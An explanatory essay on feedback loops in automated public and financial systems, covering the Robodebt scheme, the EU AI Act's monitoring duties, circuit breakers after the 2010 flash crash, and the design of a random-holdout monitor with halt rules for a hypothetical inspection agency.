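Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. It had no model to retrain. The government presented the scheme as a way to recover overpayments.

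The scheme miscalculated debts because it often divided a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this becomes a debt of A$5,850 that the person doesn't owe.

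Recipients then had to prove the calculation wrong. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, quotes the inquiry's criticism that many had neither the means nor the ability to supply years-old income details through an online system. The scheme therefore treated people who could not find an old payslip much like people who had been overpaid.

Robodebt's output was a debt notice, which doesn't alter the tax record used for the next calculation. The system could therefore repeat the same mistake without using its own results as input, like an inspection schedule based on a fixed list of building ages. If there was a feedback loop, it ran through the justification for the scheme.

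The conditions for a feedback loop were certainly present in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The 2015 federal budget counted on the scheme to help save well over A$1 billion. Every false debt that went unchallenged would count towards that total, and a more accurate calculation would appear to reduce the savings. But the forecast was made before the scheme began, so it shows a motive, not feedback. There would be a loop only if officials then used the debts they had raised as proof that overpayment was widespread and the scheme should continue or grow. This could plausibly explain why the scheme lasted, but the savings target alone doesn't prove it.

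The evidence that officials ignored warnings is much firmer. The royal commission into the scheme heard that officials had disregarded serious questions and advice about its legality (The New Daily, 2023). Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the commission's report describes a scheme known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a section on people and bodies that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, including government lawyers, an appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner.

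In 2019, after earlier inquiries had failed to stop the scheme, the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. In 2020 the government reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The government also cut to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commision*, 2024). The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and found that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

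### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

Inquiries like the Australian commission provide valuable evidence because they can demand it. The commission issued 380 formal demands for information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). With that much material, investigators can put events in order and find out who knew what before each decision. This may be the best evidence available for a loop through the justification, since nobody can randomly assign budget targets to ministries. A log of risk scores would also never show that the Dutch tax administration issued a denial in 2017 and corrected it in 2019.

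Inquiries usually set out to assign responsibility, not to measure a feedback loop's gain. The Australian commission examined how, by whom and why the scheme was set up, and how the government handled concerns about it. The Dutch committee of 2020 asked what ministers and senior officials had known. Its conclusion that they could have reduced the harm is convincing, because a milder rule on repayments would have done so regardless of whom the office checked. To determine whether the model's past selections changed its later ones, an inquiry would also have to know whom the office would have checked otherwise.

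Politics can also affect an inquiry. Australia's opposition leader, Peter Dutton, accused the government of timing the commission's report to influence a by-election. The New Daily noted that the reporting date was set a week before the resignation that caused the by-election, which answers his complaint. Still, a new government had ordered an investigation into its rivals' programme. The inquiry's documents and sworn testimony are more reliable than politicians' speeches about them.

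Inquiries are least informative about how common these loops are, because governments rarely investigate a system that seems to be working. Suppose 100 agencies use risk scores and 40 of their systems contain a loop. If scandals lead to inquiries at 20 percent of the agencies with a loop and 5 percent of the others, there will be eight inquiries into systems with a loop and three into systems without one. Someone who read all 11 reports would conclude that 73 percent of systems contain a loop, when the true figure is 40 percent. If loops instead stay hidden and make scandals less likely, the same reader would underestimate how common they are.

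A better estimate would require examining systems that nobody has complained about. The Dutch government has recently looked at automated risk selection more broadly. In a 2026 note available on the site 1848, the cabinet reports no sign that current practice breaks the European ban on fully automated decisions, but says that efforts to prevent discrimination and increase transparency are not yet structural. A survey of feedback loops would have to ask each agency more specifically whether the results of its past checks help to choose the next ones.

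## Monitoring rules and stopping rules for institutions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require the developers of some systems to address feedback loops. The act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, lending, education, public benefits and policing. The feedback-loop requirement in Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, according to AI Act Explorer's *Article 15*. Their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take "appropriate mitigation measures" against any loops that remain.

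### What Article 15(4) leaves out

Shop recommenders and ordinary social media feeds are not on the Act's high-risk list. The list's law-enforcement entries mostly concern judgements about individuals, so a crime forecast that ranks places may not be covered either. The Act doesn't apply at all to purely military systems.

The restriction to systems that "continue to learn" matters more, because a system can be in a loop without learning. The rules behind the Vietnam security score, for example, stayed the same while bombing changed the answers that went into it. Read narrowly, the phrase could also exclude a model that staff replace once a year with a retrained version, as Rotterdam did.

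Article 10 fills part of the gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The requirement applies whether or not the system keeps learning. Deman (2026) points out that Article 10 is mainly about preventing bias before release, whereas a loop starts only once people use the system. Deman also criticises the phrase "as far as possible" as too vague, with no case law yet to clarify it.

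Both articles treat loops as a problem of bias. Neither deals with the justification route.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. The results feed into the risk management that Article 9 requires. Other articles call for automatic logs and for a stop button or similar mechanism that halts the system in a safe state.

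An institution could build a good loop monitor from these parts, but the Act doesn't require a random comparison group. A developer could therefore collect years of accuracy figures from a loop that has already settled and find nothing wrong. AI Act Explorer's *Article 72* also excludes sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement agencies from the monitoring duty, so the developer of a policing tool may never see the records it would need.

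Article 72 requires monitoring to include interactions between AI systems "where relevant", so Deman's claim that no provision covers bias arising from such interactions is slightly overstated.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, with fixed dates as the latest possible start (European Commission's presentation to member states, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped the link to standards and kept the fixed dates. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

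| System | When Article 15(4) applies |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as hiring or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant design change |
| Other older system | Only after a significant design change |

A system is "older" if it was on the market or in use before the date for its type. A supplier that sells one copy of a credit-scoring product before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Article 72 also has no practical effect before these dates, because no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and these would be a natural place to recommend random holdouts.

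### Guidance for American banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to keep checking the model as clients and markets change. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

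The guidance's sections on validation and monitoring don't mention feedback loops, and comparing forecasts with outcomes won't expose a self-fulfilling forecast. But the guidance recommends that banks consider how their models depend on one another, and its account of who should challenge a model is more useful than anything in Article 15(4).

It also has less legal force. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A formula like Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside both the American guidance and the European Act.

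### How selling fed further selling in 2010

Neither regime sets a threshold at which a system must stop, but stock and futures exchanges do. Their *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a large price move, are the best-documented automatic stops on a feedback loop.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

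High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The resales raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

Suppose traders resell each contract ten times. One sale by the program then adds 11 contracts to the volume, and the program sells 9 percent of 11, or 0.99 of a contract, in response, so the loop's gain is almost 1. With 20 resales, the gain is about 1.9. A price limit would have interrupted this process, but the program didn't have one.

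At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. This suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers time to return, but we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it. The official account left out one contributor, Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash.

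### Price bands and the rush before a halt

The futures pause did not protect individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from their values shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Since 2013, American exchanges have used price bands to prevent such trades. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the best quotes stay at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

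Trading can also halt across the whole market. It normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the index did not fall as far as 13 percent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But its members had an interest in the rules, and there was no comparable market without halts. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) had a better comparison for individual shares in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices reflect new information, but that volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards.

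A halt can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. In the *magnet effect*, traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt hurry to sell as the price approaches the threshold. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5 percent fall and a full closure at 7 percent. On the fourth trading day, the market fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed after the halt, the fall reached 7 percent within a couple of minutes, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode is only suggestive evidence of a magnet effect. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence was weak for the lower limit, which matters more in a panic.

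For other institutions, the Chinese case is a reason to leave a wide gap between a first warning and a full stop.

### A monitor for an inspection agency

An exchange can see prices change within a second, while an inspection agency may wait a year for useful figures. A hypothetical agency is responsible for 80,000 premises and makes 20,000 inspections a year. A model chooses where to send inspectors, and staff retrain it each year on the results. Inspectors find a violation on about 15 percent of targeted visits, but only 5 percent of all premises have one.

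The agency should first list the ways its output could return as input.

| Route | How this year's visits could affect next year's | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Recorded violations become training examples | Violation rates in random and targeted visits |
| World | Owners make repairs, or fines use up the repair money | Later conditions at premises visited by chance and at others, plus a measure from outside the agency |
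| Justification | The violation count supports a bigger budget | Which figures the budget request uses |

The agency then reserves 2 percent of its inspections, or 400 visits, as a random holdout. Someone outside the inspection team draws the addresses from the full register before the model runs. For every visit, the agency records the model version, the score, the reason for the visit and the result, even when inspectors find nothing. Without these records, investigators may not be able to reconstruct the loop later, as happened with the Dutch benefits model.

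If 5 percent of the random visits find a violation, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points

Comparing two years combines two such errors, which multiplies the margin by √2, so a change between years must exceed about 3 points before the agency can distinguish it from chance. The agency would miss a real change of 3 points about half the time. It would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise only if the true rate roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 percent.

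| Random visits a year | Share of all inspections | Margin in one year | Change needed between two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | ±2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5% | ±1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,600 | 8% | ±1.1 points | 1.5 points |

The smallest sample, 400 visits, is enough for the agency as a whole but too small for comparing its districts. With ten districts, it would yield only about two violations in each.

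A useful model should find more violations than random selection would, so the gap between 15 and 5 percent is not evidence of a loop, but changes in the gap matter. If the targeted rate rises to 20 percent while the random rate stays at 5, violations have probably not become much more common. The model may have improved, or inspectors may be recording more violations at the premises it selects. Either way, the director can't use the increase as evidence of a growing problem.

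The random visits can also help measure the gain. A year later, the agency checks what share of the 400 premises the model has scheduled for another visit and compares it with the share for the rest of the register. Suppose the figures are 28 and 25 percent. About a quarter of the 400 would have received a visit anyway, so the draw added only 0.75 of a visit per address, and the estimated gain is 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, with a margin of error of about ±0.06. This result would rule out a strong loop that runs through each building's own file, but not a weak one. The comparison would not detect a loop in which one building's result changes the scores of similar buildings through retraining.

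### Setting the threshold

A reasonable trigger is the change in the targeted rate minus the change in the random rate. Its standard error in this example is about 1.6 points, nearly all of it from the 400 random visits. The agency could set a warning at two standard errors and a halt at three.

| Level | Trigger | False alarms | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3.2 points | About one year in 44 | No expansion while reviewers look for the cause |
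| Halt | 4.7 points | About one year in 740 | Retraining stops and inspectors switch to a fixed schedule |

These odds apply to a single comparison each year. If the agency tracked ten unrelated measures and issued a warning when any of them crossed the lower threshold, it would have about a one in five chance of a false warning each year. It should choose its main measure in advance and treat the others as clues. The higher threshold would also miss some real divergences, and one of 4.7 points would trigger a halt only half the time.

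The loop would continue after retraining stopped if the old model still used each building's record of past violations. The agency therefore needs to prepare another way to choose which buildings to inspect, such as a schedule based on building age, before the halt. Complaints about immediate danger should still lead to inspections. In a hospital, switching off a helpful model could lead to deaths, so the safe fallback might be to keep the current version running and stop only its updates.

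### Who can stop the system

The halt should take effect automatically, as it does on an exchange, so that nobody has to argue for it first. Restarting should require a decision by someone whose pay, promotion and budget don't depend on the number of inspections or violations, such as a chief statistician or an outside auditor with a fixed term. The Federal Reserve's idea of effective challenge applies here, because independence achieves little if the director can ignore the reviewer. The director could appeal, but only in writing and with the reasons published.

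Someone who isn't judged on volume may have the opposite incentive, to keep the system off and avoid blame. A deadline for the review would help, and so would a published estimate of the violations the agency missed during the halt.

### Cost and gaming

At the rates in this example, 400 random visits would find 20 violations and 400 targeted visits would find 60, so the holdout would miss only about 40 violations out of 3,000, or 1.3 percent. The true loss is probably smaller, because the random visits replace the targeted visits with the lowest scores. About 380 owners without violations would also receive a visit, a modest burden for a building inspection but a much heavier one for a fraud investigation.

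Gaming could do more damage, because inspectors might search less thoroughly if they knew that a visit was random. Their schedules therefore shouldn't show why an address is on the list. Skipped visits can also distort the results. Suppose inspectors find violations in 5 percent of the visits they complete, but they miss 40 of the 400 visits, and a quarter of the missed premises have violations. The true rate is then 7 percent. That two-point error is as large as the whole margin of error from chance, so the agency should report every missed visit and send someone back instead of substituting an easier address.

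Managers who expect a halt could also act before it happens, as traders do, by rushing through a retrained model or a larger contract before the annual figures come out. The agency can reduce this incentive by making approvals provisional until the figures arrive and letting the reviewer reverse any expansion from the preceding three months.
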